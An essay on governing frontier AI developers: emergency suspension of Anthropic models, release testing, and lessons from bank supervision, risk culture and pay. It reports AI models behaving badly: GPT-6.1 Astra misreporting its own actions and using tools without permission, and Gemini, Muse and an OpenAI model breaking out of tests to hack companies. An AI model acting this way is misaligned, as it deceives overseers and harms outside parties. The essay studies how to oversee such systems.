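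Testing before release did not prevent the order against Anthropic. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. According to Sexton, the officials Amazon alerted had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

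Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. DW reported that a small group of American cybersecurity firms had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers have little idea what would trigger or end an order.

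Export controls were poorly suited to this purpose. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 while Anthropic's own foreign engineers could not. The controls did take effect quickly, which would matter a great deal if the danger were real. But they worked only because Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall them.

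The Atlantic Council article recommends that officials produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a model, and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing them. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if that information can lead to a ban. This is a serious problem for any system that combines voluntary testing with the power to withdraw models, and a reason to make testing mandatory.

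### Who runs the gate

Test results rarely settle whether a model should be released. If 3 of the 30 models in a year are dangerous, a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would flag, on average, 2.4 dangerous models and 2.7 safe ones. More than half of the flagged models would be safe, and 0.6 dangerous ones would pass. Someone has to decide whether to block every flagged model or to investigate further and let some through. Officials will probably block too many if they expect to take the blame for a disaster, and too few if they are anxious to stay ahead of China.

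Personal and political relationships can also influence the decision. Sexton asks whether officials would have issued the same order over a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities, or whether they were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to detect.

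Private auditors would be further from the White House. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would have auditors report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. But developers would pay the auditors, and Sexton warns that the auditors could become rubber stamps. The bill also does not require anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public.

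Developers already decide for themselves whether to release a model, and in the autumn two of them held models back. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

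The cancellation was a good decision, though OpenAI did not sacrifice very much by making it. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Altman described the cancellation as the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product, so the episode is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that pleased its customers but endangered other people.

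Anthropic's decision is closer to that case. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, Scripps News reported. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards too weak to prevent misuse, which mostly harms people who are not Anthropic's customers. Amodei called the delays costly, and they came less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut. But thezvi had argued in September that Anthropic was far enough ahead at the high end to hold back its next models without much loss. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, so it can end the pause at any time.

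### Harm before release

Restrictions on releasing a model don't control what it does inside the company before release. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so a release licence would not have prevented the breach. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes similar cases at two of OpenAI's rivals. Google's Gemini broke into three companies by guessing a password or using credentials it had found in public. Meta's Muse reached the internet because of a mistake in the set-up of a test that an outside security firm was running, and hacked another company.

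These incidents all happened during testing. A law that required more tests of hacking ability before release, without also setting rules for containing those tests, would lead developers to run more of the kind of experiment that went wrong in 2026.

Strict limits on release might increase internal deployment. A model that the company cannot sell is still useful for research, and the company can run it on chips that would have served customers. OpenAI plans to use the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for future versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A waiting period would limit internal work on more capable successors, but it would not prevent a test from escaping its intended environment.

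Some proposals do cover unreleased models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders could cover models still in development. Amodei now wants risk assessments to include models that developers use only internally. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory incident reports and more outside visibility into internal deployments, because voluntary reports have proved insufficient.

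The case for keeping restrictions on release is that misuse by the public still begins there. Before release, a criminal has to steal the model or recruit an insider. Afterwards, an account and a jailbreak may be enough, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. Release also gives many more people access. If one person in a million would try to cause a catastrophe, a model with 200 million users would have about 200 such users, while a developer with 5,000 staff would most likely have no such employees.

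Testing at release makes sense for misuse but comes late for loss of control, because a developer needs those results before it first gives a model access to the company's own systems. Amodei's June proposal includes loss of control among its four risks but would give the government power only over release.

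## Supervisors with access to the company's inner workings

A licence gives officials a say when a developer wants to release a model, but by then a test may already have gone wrong. Supervisors would follow the company's decisions while it was still training and testing the model. Bank supervisors have worked this way for decades, and economists have measured some of the results.

### From a routine report to an order

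In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills defines supervision by two powers. Officials can get private information outside a formal investigation, by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing employees at every level. They also have discretion over how to respond, whether by giving informal advice, requiring a change, delaying a launch or, in an extreme case, revoking a licence. They need the information to judge what to do and the discretion to act on it before a disaster develops.

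Wills would have the law bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accept supervision. This is a structural rule, but a company can satisfy it by letting supervisors in. Wills expects companies to cooperate because those that are open about their problems can hope for lighter treatment.

The longer paper behind Wills's post, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only when no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. Wills argues that frontier AI qualifies, largely because it changes too fast for detailed rules and its worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors could learn about the industry now, and the government could hold back stricter measures until it had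 grounds for them. This is a good argument if serious danger develops over years, but weaker if it develops over months.

Suppose OpenAI had had such supervisors in 2026 and had sent them a weekly list of security incidents. In late May, the list includes a model that used internet access it should not have had. The supervisors ask about it at their regular meeting with the testing team, who say they have closed the gap. If the supervisors are not satisfied, they open an examination. They read the logs, interview the on-call staff and ask executives what they know. They would probably have found that the executives knew very little.

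American bank supervisors would then issue a written finding, called a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it was urgent. The finding describes the problem and usually sets a timetable for fixing it. The bank drafts a plan, and the supervisors approve it and track progress. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) explains that these findings are generally confidential. If the bank does too little, supervisors can issue a public enforcement order, impose fines, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers. For OpenAI, the equivalent might have been an order to stop all tests of hacking ability until someone outside the testing team had checked the isolation.

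The supervisors would have had only six or seven weeks, between the sightings in May and the breach in July, to get from the weekly list to the order.

### Dedicated teams and whole companies

Supervisors can move faster if they already know the company. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American banking groups. The US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Both regulators combine a constant flow of routine information with occasional in-depth examinations.

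Giving supervisors access to a company's inner workings is expensive, and most industries manage without it. A regulator can examine a new toaster thoroughly before it goes on sale and then check the factory once a year. But an AI developer constantly changes its models, tools and tests, and it may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. A company can also learn to fill in a standard form in the most flattering way, and it is harder to prepare for a supervisor who may ask anything. The cost is bearable because there are few frontier developers.

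A team that watches one company can miss a problem that several companies share. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors more often examined the same subject at many banks at once. An AI supervisor would have needed to do this too, since models at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all broke out of tests.

The law also has to define which companies need supervisors. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that it should pick out companies instead of models, for example by their annual spending on AI research or on computing power. With a threshold for models, lawmakers would have to decide what counts as training. They would need rules on whether to include the computing power used to generate artificial training data or run failed experiments, and whether to count all use of a model that keeps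 learning after release. They would also have to decide whether to cover a small but powerful model if its developer had used a model above the threshold to discover its design. Different states might give different answers, and developers would have a reason to stay just below each threshold.

Some hazards also aren't tied to a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the handling of secret algorithms and the risk that an insider sabotages a safety system. They think dangerous properties are most likely to emerge during training, when outsiders find them hardest to detect. For now, they say, the main purpose of regulation may be to give the government and the public better evidence about the risks, and a rule that applied only to finished models would serve that purpose badly.

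A spending threshold would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying a larger rival. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and their uses still have a role, and such a company is probably the best reason to keep some. But the case for supervising whole developers is strong, because supervisors examine decisions, such as the one to let the test continue on 27 June, and these often concern several models at once.

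### What banks did with fewer supervisors, and with more

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. Simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would make supervision look harmful. Economists therefore look for banks that gained or lost supervisors for reasons unrelated to those worries.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, studied a sudden loss of supervisors in the American savings and loan industry. Its banks, called thrifts, took deposits and mostly made home loans, and twelve regional bodies supervised them. In September 1983 the body responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better transport links. It moved in a hurry and gave its staff little help with relocating, and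 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Most of those who moved were clerical staff, and only two were field supervisors, who had to cover nearly 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered a normal maximum.

The thrifts still had to obey the same rules as thrifts elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the affected district with other districts over the same period and found that the share of assets in risky property investments grew about 5 percentage points more there, or about 3.5 points more after they adjusted for local economic conditions and the state of each thrift. Those investments had made up about 7.5% of the district's thrift assets at the start, so the loss of supervisors apparently raised their share by roughly half. The gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. Early in 1986, other districts lent 250 supervisors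 and examiners for a six-week blitz, and the extra risk-taking stopped.

Texas was also having an oil boom, which might have encouraged property lending anyway. The researchers therefore compared Arkansas with Missouri, which belonged to another district, because neither state produced much oil. Thrifts in Arkansas still took more risk. Commercial banks in the affected district, which had different supervisors, showed no such increase. The effect was about the same at better- and worse-capitalised thrifts, so it does not seem to have come only from owners with little left to lose.

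As a share of their assets, failed thrifts in the district cost the government's insurance fund roughly 30 percentage points more than failed thrifts elsewhere, partly because supervisors were slower to close them. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), adds that thrifts with less oversight grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

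This is the most persuasive evidence for supervision, and it applies to AI better than its age suggests. AI developers have hardly any supervisors now, so the useful comparison is between almost none and a reasonable number. One difference is that thrift supervisors knew which loans were risky. Congress had only recently let thrifts expand into these investments, but lenders already had long experience with them.

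Hirtle and her colleagues studied whether extra attention from supervisors helps banks that are already supervised. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, and the largest banks in each district get the most attention. A bank could be among the top five in its district while a similar bank elsewhere was not. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that top-five banks received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than similarly sized banks outside the top five.

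The researchers matched these banks with others of similar size, market share, structure and mix of lending. Bad loans made up a 15% to 25% smaller share of lending at the closely watched banks. A 20% increase in supervisory hours went with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which the researchers consider equivalent to an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The closely watched banks did not grow noticeably more slowly or earn less. Most of the benefit came during recessions, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020), which covers 1991 to 2014. Supervision may therefore look like a waste of money in good years.

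Hirtle and her colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the quality of supervision, and that differences in competition might explain part of the result. They also worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks. They don't know exactly how the extra hours helped. Supervisors may give a bank's own risk managers more influence over their colleagues, which would fit the earlier finding that banks with powerful risk officers did better in the financial crisis.

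### Two banks that failed under supervision

California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put its customers' deposits, most of them above the insured limit, into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

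Supervisors had known for a long time that Silicon Valley Bank was badly run. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021 supervisors criticised how it managed the risk of running short of cash, and in May 2022 they told it that its risk-management programme was not effective. They first lowered its ratings in August 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal order to fix these weaknesses, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

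The review blames a habit of gathering more evidence and seeking consensus. A new team took over in 2021, when the bank became large enough for stricter supervision, and inherited its satisfactory rating. After finding serious weaknesses in November, staff wondered whether they could reasonably change a rating that was only a few months old. They also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. According to the Federal Reserve, the number of supervisory staff fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the industry's assets grew by 37%. Yet every year from 2019 to 2022, the Federal Reserve's head office rated the supervisory programmes of its San Francisco branch, which supervised the bank, as "Strong" or "Effective".

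According to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), the supervisors were assertive rather than timid, but they concentrated on processes instead of the risks that brought the bank down. Their list of 31 findings gives this some support. Only one was specifically about interest-rate risk and six were about liquidity, while about a dozen were about computer systems and data security. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they raised them only as advice until November 2022.

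Both explanations are plausible, and for AI the second is probably the more useful warning. A supervisor could confirm that a developer had a safety framework, a committee and a signature on every form, and still miss a test machine with a route to the internet. Supervisors would also have to work out which findings matter most in this industry. Poor password control was a side issue at Silicon Valley Bank, but it would be central at a company whose models can break out of their test environments.

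Credit Suisse failed in the same month, after years of scandals and losses, and the Swiss authorities supported its takeover by UBS. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them rated high or critical risk (FINMA, 2023). It had also restricted some of the bank's business and demanded more capital. The bank met its capital and liquidity requirements throughout, but its customers no longer trusted it.

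FINMA says it reached the limits of its legal powers. It wanted the power to fine banks and to hold named senior managers responsible for their areas, and a firmer legal basis for intervening in pay. FINMA (2024) repeated that, unlike supervisors in other countries, it lacked the power to fine banks or intervene earlier. FINMA had a reason to blame the law, since it had just lost one of its two largest banks. Its complaint may still be fair, but the Federal Reserve could already fine banks and restrict their growth, and it did not stop Silicon Valley Bank in time.

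FINMA's 382 points average about three every two weeks for five years. Managers who receive demands at this rate may treat them as paperwork. The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank's board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise.

Reviews of failed banks make supervision look less effective than statistical studies do, because supervisors' successes mostly stay confidential. The studies are therefore a better guide to what supervision usually achieves, which is a useful reduction in risk. A reduction in risk is less reassuring for AI than for banking, where governments can usually deal with the damage from an occasional failure.

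### Who would do the supervising

Four kinds of supervisor have serious support. They differ most in their power to stop something.

| Supervisor | Who pays | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Internal documents, meetings and staff | Deployment, and in extreme cases the licensed activity itself |
| Licensed private verifier | The developer | Unredacted records and assessments at any time | Nothing directly, but it can ask the government for an emergency order |
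| Industry body | Developers jointly | Models for up to 30 days before release | Release in the United States, once review becomes compulsory |
| Embedded evaluator | Not settled in general | Roughly what an employee sees | Nothing directly |

Of these supervisors, only a government agency would have both powers in Wills's definition. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that outside audits alone are not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X. The drawback is that an agency answers to politicians. The order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June showed that an administration can act quickly and with little explanation.

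Under the FRONTIER Act, private organisations would inspect AI developers, while the government would keep the power to issue orders. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on 23 July, with Lori Trahan among its sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they followed it. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment. Amuse on X describes these as developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years.

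The verifier's job would be broader than the auditor's. It would judge whether the framework was good enough, including for models that the developer used only internally. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says that the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by someone who helped develop the verifier approach, CAISI, the government's testing body, would work with other agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk was acceptable, instead of leaving that decision to the company.

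The bill is a compromise between regulating companies and regulating models. A developer's size determines its heaviest duties, but the definition of a frontier model still depends on a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) counts computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. This addresses one gap in older thresholds, but it doesn't cover the computing a model uses to answer questions.

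The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders would deal with imminent catastrophes, according to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation. The bill is weaker on problems that are serious but not yet urgent. Bank supervisors do most of their work on such problems, using findings, deadlines and restrictions. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the verifier model and welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps early. Without them, a verifier that found a badly isolated test environment in May might have had to wait until the danger was imminent before anyone could issue an order.

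The bill is not law. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the House might vote on a combined AI bill in December.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers fund FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under his proposal, developers would submit models for testing before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that month.

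The Council's article compares this with credit ratings, where companies paid the agencies that rated them, a system that lost the public's trust in 2008. FINRA requires public representatives on its board to outnumber those from the industry, though the article notes that the public representatives' interests can also shift over time. The article recommends that AI companies' money fund shared testing tools but not the writing of safety standards. This seems sensible, since helping to pay for a measuring instrument gives a company less influence than helping to decide what counts as safe. However, the body Hassabis proposed would mainly review models before release, so it would see much less of a developer's daily decisions than a bank supervisor sees of a bank's.

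In September Amodei promised to embed evaluators such as METR in Anthropic, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. METR has in the past relied on donations and declined payment from developers for its evaluations, which makes it more independent than an auditor paid by the company it audits.

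The evaluators could have learned about OpenAI's May sightings sooner than any agency. But the role Amodei describes for them doesn't include the power to stop a test, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them away. A law could fix both problems by guaranteeing their access and requiring them to report serious concerns to an agency that can issue orders. The agency would need fewer experts of its own, though still enough to recognise a serious report.

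### The duties that already exist

American developers have some new obligations, but these fall well short of supervision in Wills's sense. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check against.

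Three states have gone further by passing laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to the financial news site The Paypers, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $35 billion takes in about every 15 minutes.

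Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The European Union's code of practice asks AI developers to promote a healthy risk culture, which none of the three state laws covers in comparable detail. The FRONTIER Act would replace the states' frontier safety rules with federal ones, according to Saxena.

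The reporting duties would probably have helped in the summer of 2026, if the incidents in May and early July had counted as serious enough to report. An official who received both reports could have connected them, which OpenAI's leaders did not do. But the second incident and the breach were only days apart, so a report made within the 15-day limit could have come too late, and these laws would not necessarily have let the official order the tests to stop.

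### Capture, expertise, gaming, leaks and discretion

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator gradually comes to serve the firms it oversees. It can happen without bribery if a supervisor hopes for a job at the company, or starts to see things as its staff do after working beside them every day. Supervision is more exposed to this than a fixed rule because supervisors have wide discretion and most of what they do is confidential.

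To keep supervisors independent, bank regulators move them to a different bank every few years, do more work away from the bank's offices, and bring in colleagues to review a team's conclusions. American law also bars senior examiners from taking a job with a bank they recently examined until a year after they leave the regulator. An AI agency could adopt all of these measures, but rotation would be more difficult with only about five companies, each with its own methods. A cooling-off period would also be harder on AI researchers, whose knowledge may be out of date after a year, so the agency might have to pay former staff during it.

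Bringing in new supervisors would not always be enough. Silicon Valley Bank got a new and larger supervisory team in 2021, but the old team's favourable rating still influenced the new team's judgement. A new team could write its own assessment before reading the previous one. Comparing several companies on the same question would also help, because a supervisor who has grown used to one developer's loose controls may notice them again after seeing a rival's stricter ones.

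Expertise is probably a harder problem than capture. Suppose an agency assigned 20 people to each of five developers, the size of the team that supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and each person cost $500,000 a year. The total would be $50 million a year, which fees on developers could easily cover. That is more than three times CAISI's budget but about 0.14% of Anthropic's revenue in the year before its stock-market listing. But 100 people with the right skills might not take the jobs, given what developers can pay them. Wills hopes that the chance to make important decisions will attract some of them.

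The agency would also have to keep its experts. The president of the Little Rock office warned before the move that supervisors' skills were not easy to find in any job market, and examinations in the district did not return to their earlier level until 1986. A developer could do similar damage, without corrupting anyone, by hiring away half of an agency's experts.

Private verifiers would draw on the same small pool of people. Amuse on X worries that too few organisations would qualify, so developers would wait months for an assessment and newcomers would run out of money. The bill partly addresses this by requiring continuing assessment only for the very large companies and having the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, study the supply of verifiers every year.

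Developers would also try to look safer than they were. In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank was exceeding its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk. It changed its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. A developer could similarly lower its measured risk by choosing a test of hacking ability on which its model did badly. Supervisors have a better chance of catching this than someone who reads only the final report, because they can ask why the method changed and run the test again. But they still depend on the company to show them where to look, and staff who want to hide something can talk in person instead of leaving a record.

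Supervisors with deep access become a target for spies and hackers. According to the Council's article, a body testing every leading developer's unreleased models would be among the world's most valuable espionage targets. Supervisors could reduce the risk by examining models on the developer's premises and never taking copies of the weights. They could also keep the teams for different developers separate, but that would make it harder to compare companies.

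Wills also warns that supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily and that companies may not know how to comply. There is evidence of arbitrary supervision in banking. Hirtle and her colleagues cite research that found persistent differences between state and federal supervisors' ratings of banks. A developer might get a strict supervisor while its rival got a lenient one, or might suspect that its supervisor was settling a political score. Written reasons, published criteria and a right of appeal would help.

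These protections can also slow supervisors down. In the case of Silicon Valley Bank, supervisory staff felt they had to show due process and collect more proof than before, which contributed to the delay. The best compromise may be to let supervisors impose short-term measures quickly and have someone else review the decision soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach to emergency orders, with administrative review and a limited right to challenge provisional orders in court. A short suspension of a hacking test would do a developer little harm, so supervisors should need much less evidence to order one than to withdraw a product that millions of people use.

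## Supervising risk culture and pay

An official reading OpenAI's incident reports in June 2026 could have learned that a model had used internet access it should not have had. The reports would probably not have explained why the news never reached the right leaders, or why executives answered two worried employees by pointing to the release schedule. Those are questions about risk culture, the shared habits and expectations that determine how staff notice, report and act on risk. A few bank supervisors examine these habits directly. Others try to change them by regulating pay, making named managers responsible and protecting staff who speak up.

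### How the Dutch central bank examines a board

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), began to supervise behaviour and culture in 2010, after concluding from the financial crisis that many boards had behaved badly within governance structures that looked adequate. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a handbook for other supervisors, explains how an examination works.

The team reads about the institution and chooses one important decision to study, such as a merger or a product launch, so that it can compare what directors were supposed to do with what they did. It then meets the board to explain the examination, because directors must cooperate but do not have to be candid.

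Each director fills in a self-assessment, although some have referred the team to their curriculum vitae instead. The team reads the minutes of meetings about the chosen decision and interviews each director separately about the part they really played. Interviewers also listen for recurring words. On one board, directors kept using the word "respect". When the team asked them all what it meant, it became clear that they were still being polite to each other, and DNB judged that this kept them from criticising proposals plainly. A survey can collect the views of employees at every level. Finally, two supervisors sit in on a board meeting, where they pay less attention to the subject than to who speaks, who gets the floor and whether anyone disagrees.

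Each interviewer sorts the findings alone before the team compares them, and the team accepts a pattern only if several methods show it. Supervisors who took no part in the examination, including some from the Dutch markets regulator, then challenge the conclusions. The team rates the institution green, orange or red. Red means the board cannot see its own risky behaviour, and DNB takes formal action quickly. Orange means the risks are serious but have usually not yet caused large financial problems. DNB then confronts the board in person, explains what it expects and checks later whether anything has changed. In some cases board members have lost their jobs.

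At OpenAI, a team using this method might have chosen to examine the decision of 27 June to let the hacking test continue. It would have asked the on-call staff what they thought would happen to them if they stopped the run, and asked executives how often anyone had stopped one. If staff in several teams said separately that nobody interrupts a test close to a release, and the records confirmed this, the supervisors could require the company to let on-call staff stop any test without permission. They could then check six months later whether anyone had done so.

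By 2015 DNB had carried out just over 50 examinations, mostly of senior management. More than half of the boards had serious problems, such as a dominant chief executive whom nobody challenged. DNB usually examined institutions that already worried it, so this proportion can't be generalised to all Dutch boards. A consultancy interviewed board members of nine institutions and other experts and reported that they liked the approach, but this doesn't show that it made the institutions safer. DNB (2023) reported that behaviour at banks had improved a great deal, though directors should still spend more time on reflection. But DNB was judging its own work, and outsiders cannot check its findings because the cases are confidential. No study compares these banks with similar ones that DNB did not examine, which is the kind of comparison the study of American thrifts made for ordinary supervision.

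The method at least requires few staff. FINSIA, a professional body for finance in Australia and New Zealand, reported that a team of 13 had performed about 100 assessments in eight years, or roughly one per person per year. At that rate, a similar team could examine each of five frontier developers twice a year. The team's head, Wijnand Nuijts, said that the method was no panacea and had to be used alongside other kinds of supervision.

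Other countries have tried cheaper methods. Global Relay's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* mentions industry-wide surveys in Britain and an Australian requirement that institutions assess themselves. These methods reach more firms, but a firm that assesses itself controls most of what the supervisor learns.

### Do bankers cheat more when they think about work?

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested whether culture changes behaviour in an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked about half of the employees about their jobs and the rest about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing which side would win money each time. They could make up to $200 by lying. Nobody could tell whether a particular person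 had lied, but an honest group should win about half of its tosses.

The bankers who had been asked about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, and those asked about work reported 58.2%, according to Discover magazine. If people lied only about losing tosses, the second group lied about roughly one in six of their losses. Employees in other industries did not become less honest when the researchers reminded them of their jobs. Cohn and his colleagues concluded that the participants' business culture tended to tolerate or encourage dishonesty, but warned that their sample could not represent banking as a whole.

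*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with 620 employees of a commercial bank in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 at one in the Middle East, and found no significant effect of thinking about work on dishonesty. Participants could win only $140, though studies of honesty have generally found that the size of the reward matters little.

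The new study was large enough to find the effect. In the original, luck alone would typically have produced a gap of about 2.8 percentage points between the two groups, so the observed gap of 6.6 points was suggestive but not overwhelming. In the larger of the new samples, luck would typically have produced a gap of 1.3 points, so an effect of the original size would have been obvious, but the observed gap was only about 1 point. Both groups at that bank reported more wins than a fair coin would be likely to produce, so some people apparently lied whether or not they were thinking about work.

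The researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). The 2014 results had received wide publicity by then. Ritter's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019) reported a reply from Cohn and his colleagues that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let their staff be tested. The bank in the original study had been involved in several high-profile legal disputes. Rahwan and her colleagues also thought that only banks confident of their culture might have agreed to take part.

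Both results can therefore be right, because banks differ. This fits DNB's practice of examining one institution at a time, and it means that one company's bad culture doesn't show that its whole industry has one. It also suggests that the AI developers with the most to hide probably won't volunteer to have their culture examined, so a supervisor needs a legal right to choose which developers to examine.

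The experiments also show that a measuring tool can easily fail in a new setting. Both teams used word puzzles to check that the questions about work had made people think about banking. In the Middle East, only two of the 71 bankers who had been asked about work completed "_ _ o c k" as "stock", while 47 wrote "clock", and many people turned "_ _ o k e r" into "cooker", a local word for an oven. The check found no difference between the groups, and the researchers could not tell whether the reminder or the puzzles had failed. A survey written for bankers might fail in similar ways at an AI developer, where staff may use "safety" to mean anything from polite chatbots to human survival.

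Even a perfect version of the experiment would measure something narrower than risk culture. An engineer who would never lie about a coin toss might still let a dangerous test continue because everyone else seemed relaxed. Asking how a company made a real decision seems a better way to assess risk culture than a laboratory game, though it relies more on the examiner's judgement.

### Pay that arrives late or goes back

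In the two-task model, rewards for easily measured work can draw effort away from safety. Deferred pay allows time for the effects of neglected safety work to appear, because the company holds back part of a bonus for several years and can cancel it if the risks turn out badly. Clawback makes employees return money they have already received. In 2017 the American bank Wells Fargo clawed back about $75 million from two former executives, in addition to pay they had already forfeited, after staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission.

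These rules do little to prevent rare disasters if they apply only after one happens. Suppose an executive can earn a $2 million bonus by skipping security work to release a model on time, and already has $8 million of deferred pay from earlier years. The shortcut has a 1% chance of causing an accident. If the company cancels the whole $10 million only after an accident, the executive loses $100,000 on average by taking the shortcut, far less than the bonus. If supervisors notice skipped work half the time and the company then cancels everything, the average loss is $5 million, more than the bonus. Rules on pay therefore need supervision that can detect the conduct itself.

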